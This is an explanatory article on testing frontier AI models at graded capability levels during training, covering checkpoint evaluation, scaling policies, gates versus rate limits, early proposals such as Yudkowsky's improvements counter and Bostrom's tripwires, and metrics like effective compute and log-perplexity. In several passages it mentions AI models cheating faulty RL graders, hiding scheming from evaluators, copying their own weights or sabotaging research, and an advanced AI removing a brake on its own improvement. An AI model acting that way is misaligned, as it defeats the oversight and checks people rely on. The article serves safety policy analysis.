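# Testing AI models at graded capability levels during development: checkpoint evaluation and scaling policies

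## What is a test at a graded capability level?

A test at a graded capability level checks whether an AI model can yet do serious harm. The developer runs it while still building the model, each time the model's abilities have grown by a limited amount. The alternative is to train the model in one long push and test the finished product shortly before release. The stepwise approach concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and companies began writing it into published rules in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had safety policies of this kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. Policies that link ability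 to safeguards in this way are called scaling policies.

### The making of a frontier model

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights set how strongly each unit in an artificial neural network influences the next, and training adjusts them until the network's output improves. Training happens in stages that often overlap, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

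Developers first pretrain the model by running billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data through the network, which learns to predict them. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The pretrained model has broad knowledge but is a poor assistant. For example, it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

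Developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples, such as radiological images, and train it with reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding it for completing tasks such as solving a maths problem or writing a program that works. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from this later training and from letting models compute for longer when in use, and less from larger models alone. So a model that tested as harmless at the end of pretraining can be much more capable some weeks later without being any larger.

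Internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, comes before release to customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) assumes that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. This internal use can begin before training ends. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic, whose staff made wide use of its Mythos model during the later stages of that model's development, and OpenAI, whose researchers used the coding system Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. In cases like these, training and use overlap, so a rule that a model must be tested before anyone uses it needs to set a date earlier than the end of training.

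### Checkpoints

Over a training run that lasts months, the developer repeatedly saves the model's weights. Each saved copy is a checkpoint. If the run crashes, the developer can resume from a checkpoint instead of starting over. If a model in RL training has learned to cheat a faulty automatic grader, engineers can fix the grader and restart from a checkpoint saved before the cheating began.

A copy stays fixed, so testers can load it on other machines and spend two weeks on it while the original continues training. A researcher at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, emphasises this advantage in *we need 3rd party training run assessments*. Tests of the final version delay the release for as long as they last, whereas tests of intermediate versions can run alongside training without causing a delay.

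The drawback of testing a saved copy is that the result is out of date when it arrives, because the live model has had two more weeks of training. To learn about the current model, a developer must pause training while the testers work, and the chips assigned to the run then sit idle or go to other jobs.

### What the tests look for

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) drew a distinction, still used in the field, between dangerous-capability evaluations and alignment evaluations. The first kind tests whether a model could do, or help someone do, something that causes severe harm. The second tests whether the model is disposed to use its abilities that way. A model might be able to break into a company's network but never attempt it unprompted, and capability thresholds mostly concern the ability.

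A quiz alone is not enough to measure the ability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder: every would-be attacker starts with some rungs in place, the model adds others, and the evaluator wants to know how many are still missing. A model adds little by giving virology facts to a virologist. The same facts might add more for someone with no training, or nothing if the hard part is the laboratory work.

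OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as METR quotes it, is an example of a graded capability level. A model reaches High if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. A developer needs several kinds of evidence to determine which level a model has reached. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much access to the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

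The scheme is graded in that different levels bring different duties. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level must also have them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The safeguard guidelines for Critical also call for halting development until the company has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

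A capability test depends on the testers getting the model to show what it can do. A model may fail a hacking test because it cannot hack, because its training makes it refuse, or because nobody gave it a terminal to type commands into. Elicitation means removing the reasons for failure other than inability. Testers fine-tune the model so that it stops refusing, improve the prompts, supply tools, and add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan and act over many steps. They do this because someone who stole the model, or a determined customer, could do the same. Under OpenAI's policy, any one round of elicitation counts as a lower bound on what the model can do. A "pass" means that these testers, with this much effort, could not elicit the dangerous ability, though the model may still have it. This distinction matters more for a half-trained model, which may not yet follow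 instructions well enough for anyone to test it properly.

### Why some tests cannot wait for release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model differs from a product like a car because owning it or using it in private can endanger people outside the company before its release. Carmakers only need to crash-test a car before they sell it, since the main danger is to whoever buys it.

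The plainest way an unreleased model could lead to harm is theft, because someone who copies the weights can use the model without the filters and account bans that the developer planned for its public service. An employee with access to the model can also misuse it long before any release test takes place. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, might pursue goals its developers never intended. It could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside machines, and METR thinks this could happen even during training. Charnock and colleagues add a slower route, in which a misaligned or compromised model used in AI research could distort safety results or poison the training data of its successors. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, a 2026 Associated Press story carried by WPXI, ties the mounting pressure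 on the industry to examples of models that appeared to evade human instructions.

METR also notes in a footnote that a company can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, and can end the risk from internal use by forbidding that use. But stopping a training run does not delete the weights, and someone may steal them as long as they exist. Security therefore has to be ready before the dangerous ability appears, so the developer has to know in advance, at least roughly, when it will appear.

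The Apollo Research post gives a different reason for testing early checkpoints. A model that learns to hide its aims may do so clumsily at first, revealing its reasoning in text that an evaluator can read, and only later learn to avoid detection. The final checkpoint might then show no sign of scheming even though an earlier one did. The post gives this combination a somewhat better than 50% chance, with considerable uncertainty, and notes that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in practice. This reason to keep and test old checkpoints is therefore speculative, while the argument from theft does not require models to develop this way.

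Release tests are still useful, because testers can only learn from the finished product whether its filters hold up against hostile customers. METR supports continuing these tests, and the objection is only to relying on them alone. Regulation still tends to do so. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI developers, whose legal duties take effect mainly at external release, with drug companies, which must send trial protocols to the American regulator before and during testing.

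### Intervals, gates and rate limits

A developer that accepts all this must still decide how to handle training during the tests. There are three quite different arrangements, which people often discuss as if they were one.

In *testing at intervals*, the developer continues training unless a test shows warning signs. The developer chooses an interval, such as a set increase in computation or a number of months, and runs a full test after each one. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set the interval at a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and elicitation.

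A *gate* stops training at a set point until stated conditions are met. A *rate limit* caps how fast capability, or a proxy for it, can grow, regardless of test results.

Suppose a developer is training a model and worries about its hacking ability, which is scored from 0 to 100. The model starts at 20 and gains 5 points a week. At 60 it would be dangerous if stolen, so the developer has decided to have much stronger security in place by then. Installing that security takes four weeks. The developer sets a warning level at 50, which leaves a safety buffer of 10 points. A quick automatic test tracks the model's score from day to day, but only a full test by experts, which takes two weeks, can confirm it.

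Under interval testing, with a full test every 10 points, the model reaches 50 in week 6. The developer saves a checkpoint, gives it to the testers and continues training. The testers report the warning in week 8. By then the model in training has reached 60, and the wait for the result has used up the whole buffer. The developer halts training immediately, but it now has a dangerous model that it cannot protect for another four weeks.

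With a gate at 50, the run stops in week 6. Testing takes until week 8 and the security work until week 12. Training then resumes, and the model reaches 60 in week 14 with the security in place. If the developer had installed the security beforehand, the gate would have delayed training by two weeks instead of six. The model would have stayed at 50 if the security had proved impossible to build.

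Now suppose the only rule is a cap on growth of 2.5 points a week. The model reaches 50 in week 12, and when the result arrives in week 14, the live model is at 55, with five points of the buffer left. But the cap doesn't require anyone to act on the result. If nobody does, the model passes 60 in week 16 and keeps improving.

| Arrangement | Model reaches 50 | Full result arrives | Live model's score by then | What follows |
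|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | Week 6 | Week 8 | 60 | Developer halts at the dangerous level, with four weeks of security work to do |
| Gate | Week 6 | Week 8 | 50 | Training stays halted until the security is ready in week 12 |
| Rate limit | Week 12 | Week 14 | 55 | Training continues at the capped pace, whatever the result |

Real abilities do not grow in a straight line, and no developer has a hacking score this tidy, but the arithmetic shows that interval testing works only if the buffer is larger than the pace of growth multiplied by the time a test takes. Here the two are equal (5 points a week for two weeks), so the warning arrives with no time to spare. If training sped up to 10 points a week, the results of the same test on the same checkpoint would arrive when the model had reached 70. A rate limit helps by slowing the growth, and it works best alongside other measures. A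 developer that combines it with interval testing halts at 55, below the dangerous level, with time to do the security work.

Actual policies and proposals mix the three, and their names don't always show which they use. CeSIA's *Evaluation Frameworks*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes company policies in general as "evaluation gated scaling", although several of them let training continue between tests and stop it only after a bad result. In September 2026 OpenAI described a mandatory alignment evaluation that its Astra model had to go through before broader internal deployment. This is a true gate, but it applies to the model's use rather than its training.

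In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a gate on training itself. According to the text quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), developers would agree on a first limit, based partly on log-perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), and would not cross it until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. Further limits would follow. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he gave neither a figure for the first limit nor a date. This gate depends little on dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers could have to wait even if their model passed every existing test, because Pachocki expects abilities that nobody is testing for yet.

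Clear examples of a rate limit are harder to find, and the nearest comes from Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people keep control of a model depends partly on developers' willingness to hold it back when something looks wrong. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the accompanying measure, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. The company is trying this out voluntarily, and Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. He presents the 14 days as a first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors without human involvement.

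Strictly, this is a waiting period. It slows one source of growth, the use of each model to help build the next, but doesn't limit how large a jump the next model can make. The legal version would also let the responsible agency extend the wait, which would make it a gate if the agency extended it until a developer had fixed some fault.

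## Why would anyone slow capability gain in order to test?

The idea behind the limits that Pachocki and Amodei proposed in 2026 goes back to at least 2001. Writers on AI risk were already designing ways to slow fast-improving systems then, although no existing program needed them.

### Controlled ascent

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a design document for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a program that rewrites its own source code. Each improvement might make the program better at finding the next one, which could lead to a "hard takeoff", a very fast climb past human intelligence.

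Yudkowsky wanted an AI capable of a takeoff to hold off until its programmers caught up on safety, a temporary delay he called a "controlled ascent". Capability can easily get ahead of safety work, because computing power and the program's skill at rewriting itself determine when a takeoff becomes possible, and neither depends on how much anyone has done to make the program safe. Taking longer to build AI doesn't help by itself, because researchers will have more computing power when they succeed, so a takeoff could start from a cruder program and then go faster.

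He proposed a simple piece of code for a primitive system, called the "improvements counter". Suppose the program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, such as new rules of thumb or better parameter settings. If it makes 50,000 within 24 hours, the counter pages the programmers, saves the program and shuts it down. The counter checks the total after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour.

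A more general version ignores elapsed time and counts only improvements that no programmer has approved. At the normal pace, about 14,000 would accumulate while the team took a two-week holiday, well under the limit of 50,000. At 10,000 an hour, the program reaches the limit in five hours unless somebody keeps approving improvements. Unlike a rate limit, this rule lets the program grow as fast as the programmers can check its changes. Yudkowsky also softened the response, so that at 50,000 the program stays on but stops improving itself, and it shuts down only if the count still reaches 51,000.

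He called all this makeshift. The counter could miss a takeoff made up of a few very good improvements, or one that ended before the count reached 50,000. A more advanced program might detect the brake and remove it as a bug. He argued that past a certain level, a brake works only if the AI's own goals give it a reason to accept the delay.

But the counter took little work to add, and Yudkowsky thought even a tiny chance of disaster deserved some precaution. Manhattan Project physicists had calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. As far as he knew, nobody had asked a comparable question before Douglas Lenat switched on Eurisko, an early program that could improve its own methods.

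### Stunting and tripwires

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses "stunting", or handicapping an AI, for example by running it on slow hardware or restricting its data. IEET, a technology-ethics institute, describes this as a dilemma in its summary of the chapter, because an AI stunted too much is just another dumb piece of software, while one stunted too little can overcome the handicap. Bostrom notes in passing that hardware limits could still be useful during development. They could regulate how quickly an intermediate system gains ability and let people test it at several levels short of superintelligence, which is the basic idea of graded testing.

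A "tripwire" is a diagnostic test that halts the system if it finds signs of danger. Some of Bostrom's tripwires watch behaviour, such as a fake internet port that triggers a shutdown if the AI tries to use it, and others watch for changes in how the AI represents its goals. The kind that matters here measures ability. Automatic tests run at frequent intervals, and if a skill is improving unexpectedly fast or coming close to the danger zone, the developers can slow or pause the system and look more closely. (The IEET summary has them shut it down, which is harsher than the book.)

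Bostrom doubted that any tripwire would contain a full superintelligence. He also noted that a working tripwire achieves nothing if impatient managers restart the system immediately, or make a superficial change to keep the tripwire from triggering again. In policy writing, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) still uses "tripwire" for capability thresholds.

*Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, raises the broader objection that stunting and tripwires only stall a dangerous AI, and meanwhile someone less careful may build an unrestrained one. On this view, they resemble slowing AI research in general, which helps only while people look for a better solution. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic, because an AI under control might help its developers reach a more stable position.

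Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists a large capability gap between "a training paradigm and a test paradigm" among the main reasons to expect alignment to be hard. "Test" probably means the new conditions a system meets after training, as it does in machine learning. The worry is that developers shape an AI's behaviour while it is weak and then rely on that behaviour when it is far stronger. Increasing capability in small steps narrows this gap, provided developers check the behaviour again at each step.

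The entry also makes Yudkowsky's point about cooperation more precise. Greater ability helps with almost any goal, so an advanced AI would by default look for ways around a limit on its own improvement. A developer who imposes the limit without removing that incentive is relying on a safety measure that the AI would try to get around. This is less of a problem when engineers decide whether a training run continues, because they can stop it without the model's agreement. The problem grows as models do more of the work of building their successors.

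### The debate of 2023

In 2023, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it might at some point be important for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast the compute behind new models grows. It also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run, and thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed limiting capability instead of compute. Developers could agree to cap the growth of frontier capability at a certain rate per year, and an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy would support the agreement. Neither document gave a figure. In 2026, OpenAI asked governments for shared safety bars that would determine when development should slow or stop.

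The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares the company's stated gradualism with its conduct. It argues that a developer committed to gradualism would release one AI, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned everything they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Even harmless chatbots had a downside, the post argues, because they sped up the whole field. The forecast date for superintelligence on Metaculus had moved from about 2043 to 2031, which would leave safety researchers eight years instead of the twenty they had expected. The post calls that shift something of an overreaction.

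In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *Is it time for a pause?*, a reply on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra and Piper sympathised, but ideally wanted developers to stop and run many safety evaluations, make the models slightly bigger, then stop and test again, over and over.

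Cotra and Piper had doubts about a single pause. Almost no company except OpenAI could have trained a model larger than GPT-4 within six months anyway. Rivals could use the time to catch up, which might push OpenAI to attempt an even bigger run than it had planned. Cotra and Piper preferred outside audits of each new generation of models, because pauses are hard to enforce.

### Hillebrandt's testing schedule

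None of these writers had said when during a training run to test. Hauke Hillebrandt (2023) proposed a schedule that August in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, a short LessWrong post. He argues that a developer can measure exactly how much computation goes into a model, but the gain from a better algorithm or dataset is much harder to foresee. So a developer with a new method shouldn't begin with a run as large as its last one.

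The developer should first train the new model with far less compute, perhaps 10^19 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in training), then pause and test it. Loss (called log-perplexity in Pachocki's proposal) is easy to measure, and some developers already tracked it during training. Testing abilities such as deception, hacking and surviving "in the wild" takes more work, and few developers seemed to do it mid-training. If the small model already beats the previous frontier model, a large jump in capability lies ahead and the developer can stop. That would be an extreme result at so small a scale, so a more sensitive check would compare the new model with an older one trained with the same small amount of compute.

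If nothing alarming turns up, training continues and the tests come closer together. Hillebrandt suggested shortening the intervals exponentially after 10^22 FLOP and never training past 10^26, where he thought scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, might exceed those of the best humans. Shorter intervals help because a developer who tests only after every tenfold increase in compute would do 90% of a 10^26 FLOP run between the last two tests, at 10^25 and 10^26.

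The last part of the scheme halts training automatically if the results show a sudden bend or jump, or if early tests suggest that the model will far exceed the frontier. He wanted a statistical test, with its significance level fixed in advance, to separate real jumps from noise. He added that a bend might also mean the model is performing below its true ability.

Hillebrandt saw several ways to misread the curve. Loss can improve early while useful abilities lag behind, so a model may look unremarkable until midway through the run or later. If a sum is marked correct only when every digit is right, gradual progress can look like a sudden leap, and an automatic stop based on that score would halt training for no good reason. A test that gave credit for correct steps would smooth out the leap. The post reports no experiment, so the schedule is only a rough proposal. The next month Anthropic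 published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which made pausing to test company policy.

### The argument in premises

These writings differ in what they fear, but together they support one argument for growing in steps:

1. Dangerous abilities may appear before anyone expects them.
2. A smaller step in capability brings a smaller surprise.
3. A problem is cheaper and safer to fix when developers find it in a weaker model.
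4. Developers will use the time they gain to fix it.

Unexpected abilities justify pausing to test only if testing works better than forecasting. If developers could predict when a model would become dangerous, they could have the security ready by then without interrupting training. Tests can also miss an ability when weak elicitation fails to bring it out, and pausing for them would then give developers false confidence.

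Small steps lead to small surprises only if abilities grow fairly smoothly. This is in tension with the first premise, which draws much of its support from accounts of sudden jumps. If slightly more training can take a model from useless to dangerous, no practical step is small enough. The two premises are compatible only if abilities are hard to predict a year ahead but change modestly from one test to the next. Hillebrandt cites research both for and against the jumps being real.

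Developers also have to control how much capability they add at each step, and a pause can make that harder. Matthew Barnett raised this objection in a Twitter thread that a reader excerpted below a copy of the Planned Obsolescence post. He argued that progress is gradual partly because no company can suddenly multiply the compute in a training run by a million. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during a ban on large runs, so if a war then led a government to lift the ban overnight, developers could take all the skipped steps at once. This is a strong objection to a long freeze, but a much weaker one to a stop of a few weeks, when little unused capacity can build up.

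A weaker model is safer to work on because it can do less damage if a repair fails, and a developer who stops early has spent less on the training run. But stopping early to make a repair helps only if the weak model already shows the problem and the repair still holds in its stronger successors. The Arbital entry gives reason to doubt that it will hold, so a developer who fixes a fault at one level has to test the fix again at the next.

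People still have to use the time well. Bostrom's impatient managers fail to do so, and so does a company that wants to do the work but expects a competitor to overtake it.

### What is the pause for?

Cotra and Piper ask what developers will use the pause to do. If they wait six months and then return to building more powerful models, very little will have changed, and the public may conclude that the pause was for show. The pause is useful if it produces binding standards, good tests of whether models are dangerous, and a wider public debate. A developer that stops without a list of questions to answer mostly just falls behind those that continue.

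The usual answer is that each new model gives researchers something to work on. Cotra and Piper write that for decades people could only speculate about alignment, but by 2023 models were capable enough for experiments on how they work, how to change their behaviour and how to notice deception. They expected five years of such work to produce a lot of progress. OpenAI similarly wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. On this view, a developer should give researchers time to study each level before moving past it, but should not stop permanently at a weak level, because researchers would run out of things to learn there.

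If stronger models teach researchers more, a developer might do better to move quickly now and slow down later. Astral Codex Ten presents this reasoning as a guess at what OpenAI believed. On this view, someone who studied factory robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about controlling today's models. A careful developer with a two-year lead can use it only once, and two extra years with models that might design superweapons are worth more than two with chatbots that say rude things. Cotra and Piper partly agree. They think the most important pause comes just before a model that could make humans obsolete, and that an earlier pause is useful mainly if it helps people recognise that moment and stop.

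But a developer can save its lead for the dangerous models only if it knows when they are near, and the case for testing assumes that nobody can reliably predict this. So even a developer that plans to pause late needs to test along the way, though most of the tests could be brief. It would stop for longer when the results were worrying or when researchers had a problem they could solve with the current model.

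## What can the levels be measured in?

A developer that wants to halt training at a certain level of hacking ability cannot measure that ability directly from day to day, so it has to track something else to decide when to test or stop. The candidates are the amount of computation used in the training run, how well the model predicts text, and its scores on various tests of ability.

A good measure is one that the developer can read during training, that tracks dangerous ability, and that outsiders can use to compare developers. It should also be hard to game, so that a developer can't easily change the number without changing the ability, or change the ability without changing the number. No measure now in use does well on all four criteria.

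| Measure | Readable during training? | Tracks dangerous ability? | Comparable across developers? | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | Yes, at any moment | Loosely | Yes | Get more ability from each operation |
| Effective compute | Yes, given an estimate of efficiency | Better, but poorly after pretraining | Poorly | Choose a convenient estimate |
| Log-perplexity | Yes, at any checkpoint | Ranks pretrained models, but gives no sign of which dangers they bring | Only with the same test text, split into tokens the same way | Add ability in later training, or train on the test text |
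| Benchmark indices and task horizons | At checkpoints that follow instructions | General ability only | Yes, if outsiders can run the tests | Train for the tests |
| Threshold-specific tests | Slowly, at checkpoints | Most directly | Poorly, since developers design their own | Elicit weakly |

### Raw training compute

Raw training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP. A developer can calculate the running total from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they have run, and can plan the final total before the run starts. The unit is also the same at every company. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the total for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

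A model trained with more compute isn't always more capable. Training compute grew roughly a hundredfold with each early GPT release, and continuing the pattern with GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). OpenAI instead used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI's decision to do more post-training on a smaller model. A compute limit set between the two models would have blocked GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing, and allowed GPT-5.

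Developers can also save compute by distillation, or training a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute, according to Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Someone has to train the large model first, but under a rule that applies to each training run separately, the small model would count as using very little compute.

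### Effective compute

Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by an efficiency gain. The gain is the factor by which better algorithms or data have cut the compute needed to reach a given capability.

Suppose a developer's last model took 10^25 FLOP to train, and a new training method would reach the same ability with a third of the compute, an efficiency gain of 3. The developer now trains a new model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Raw compute has doubled, but effective compute is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times that of the last model. If the rule is to test after every fourfold increase, a developer who counts raw compute will not test the new model.

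The result then depends on the size of the gain, which nobody knows well. Ho collected published estimates for pretraining that range from 1.1× to 300× per year. His own best guess, which also covers later training, is 10× per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three lower estimates, all around 3× or 4× per year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end.

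If a developer doubles its raw compute and has a year of such progress, its effective compute grows by a factor of 4 at the bottom of Ho's range, 20 at his best guess and 100 at the top. Testing at every fourfold increase would mean one, two or three tests, respectively.

Much of the spread comes from a lack of data. Researchers outside the companies often don't know how much compute a model took, so they fit trend lines to a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports estimates from this method that range from 2-fold to 400-fold yearly reductions in compute, with a median of about 10-fold, and calls the method quite unreliable. A developer has full records for its own models and can make better estimates, but two problems remain.

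One problem is that the gain from a new method depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. In Ho's account of the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, though this figure is shaky because it lies five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Still, a developer who tests a new method on a small model, which is the cheapest way to try it, could badly underestimate its effect in the full run.

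The other problem is that whether two models are "equally capable" depends on the test. Eli, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, estimates the gain at roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times a year when researchers compare models on perplexity or on general-knowledge and science questions, and at more than 10 times a year on maths and coding. A developer worried about hacking would presumably want the coding figure, but a single number for effective compute can use only one. Two companies that chose different figures could report very different growth in effective compute for similar models.

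### Gains after pretraining

RL training makes both measures less reliable. A developer can include RL operations in the total, but an RL operation may add far more or far less ability than a pretraining operation. According to Epoch AI, reasoning models, which learn through RL to work through a problem in writing before they answer, were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Ho notes that none of the estimates he collected fully captures gains from later training, because companies publish too little about the compute they use for it.

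Longer reasoning at the time of use is harder still to count, since it adds nothing to the training total. The same checkpoint might fail at a problem in a few seconds but solve it in several hours, even though its training compute and effective compute have not changed. The developer could state how much computation it allowed per task in its tests, but someone who stole the weights could allow more. So a limit on training compute does not firmly limit what people can do with the finished model.

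### Log-perplexity

Log-perplexity measures what pretraining directly improves, which is the prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). The developer holds back some text that the model has never trained on, runs the model through it, and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

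If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the natural logarithms of those probabilities add up to about −3.32, so the log-perplexity is 3.32 / 4, or 0.83. A better model that gave the third token 0.3 instead of 0.2 would score 0.73. Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity, so the first model's perplexity is 2.3. On average, that model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens, an interpretation that *Mind the Gaps* (2026) also gives.

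Pachocki argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026 along with internal figures that companies normally keep secret. The perplexities in the third column follow from his figures if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
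| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Later model, unnamed | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | New "transformative" abilities, so far unknown |

The differences look small. GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 37%, compared with about 47% for the model that solved open problems.

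Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and later training mostly draws them out, so the small differences matter. He also argues that the measure will last. Running GPT-2 on today's benchmarks would make little sense, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the benchmarks of GPT-2's day, scoring too near the maximum for them to separate good models from better ones.

Using log-perplexity instead of effective compute avoids the need to estimate efficiency gains, because the score falls if a better algorithm improves the model's predictions. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, gives this as a reason to pace development by log-perplexity rather than compute, in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi.

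But a developer cannot predict from the score what a model will be able to do. Pachocki himself writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. A developer whose model scores 0.70 can tell that it has gone beyond all earlier ones, but not whether to check it for hacking, virology or something else.

### Objections to log-perplexity

Pachocki lists four weaknesses. The first is that companies are hard to compare, because developers use different test texts and different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose a model's −ln p terms for a file add up to 800. The log-perplexity is 0.8 if the tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, but 1.0 if it splits the file into 800 longer ones.

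*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* measured 19 models on Wikipedia text and found that tokenizers could shift perplexity by up to 21.6%. That is about as large as the entire fall in perplexity from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's mathematical model, which is about 21%. The effect may be smaller on OpenAI's test text, but critics have asked whether the published series corrects for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

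Microsoft has shown that log-perplexity can be compared between companies' models in favourable conditions. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft already used OpenAI's tokenizer, and OpenAI let it use the same test text. Suleyman called this a special case. For other companies he suggested bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the text in bytes, because that length does not depend on the tokenizer.

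The companies would still need a shared test text. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood's notes on that model, explain that a model can do well by memorising if the test text resembles its training data, and that OpenAI knows its private code is not on the internet. Sharing the code with competitors would make scores comparable but also let them train on it. The set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the published curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

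Company code is also a narrow test. Pachocki says in a footnote that the ability to predict code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. A developer could therefore game a limit by leaving much of the code out of pretraining, which would keep the model's log-perplexity on this test high, and then teaching the model to program later. Developers normally want log-perplexity to be as low as possible, but a limit would give them a reason to keep the model looking less capable than it is.

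Another of Pachocki's four points is that log-perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. A model with a lower score may not even make more correct predictions. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show that if a model becomes more confident without a large enough rise in accuracy, a less accurate model will score better. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Model A is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 60%. Model B is right 85% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Model A's log-perplexity is 0.59 and Model B's is 0.70. The less accurate model gets the lower, and therefore better, score because confident mistakes raise log-perplexity sharply.

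This matters less for a series of large models from one company, where accuracy and log-perplexity usually improve together. Mowshowitz's objection still applies there, because nearly everything about AI models has improved over time. Mathematical results appeared at a score of about 0.76, but that does not show that the lower score caused them.

The third weakness on Pachocki's list is that log-perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. For example, chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its score. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score nearly the same in OpenAI's own data, although they are almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after the pretraining stage, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

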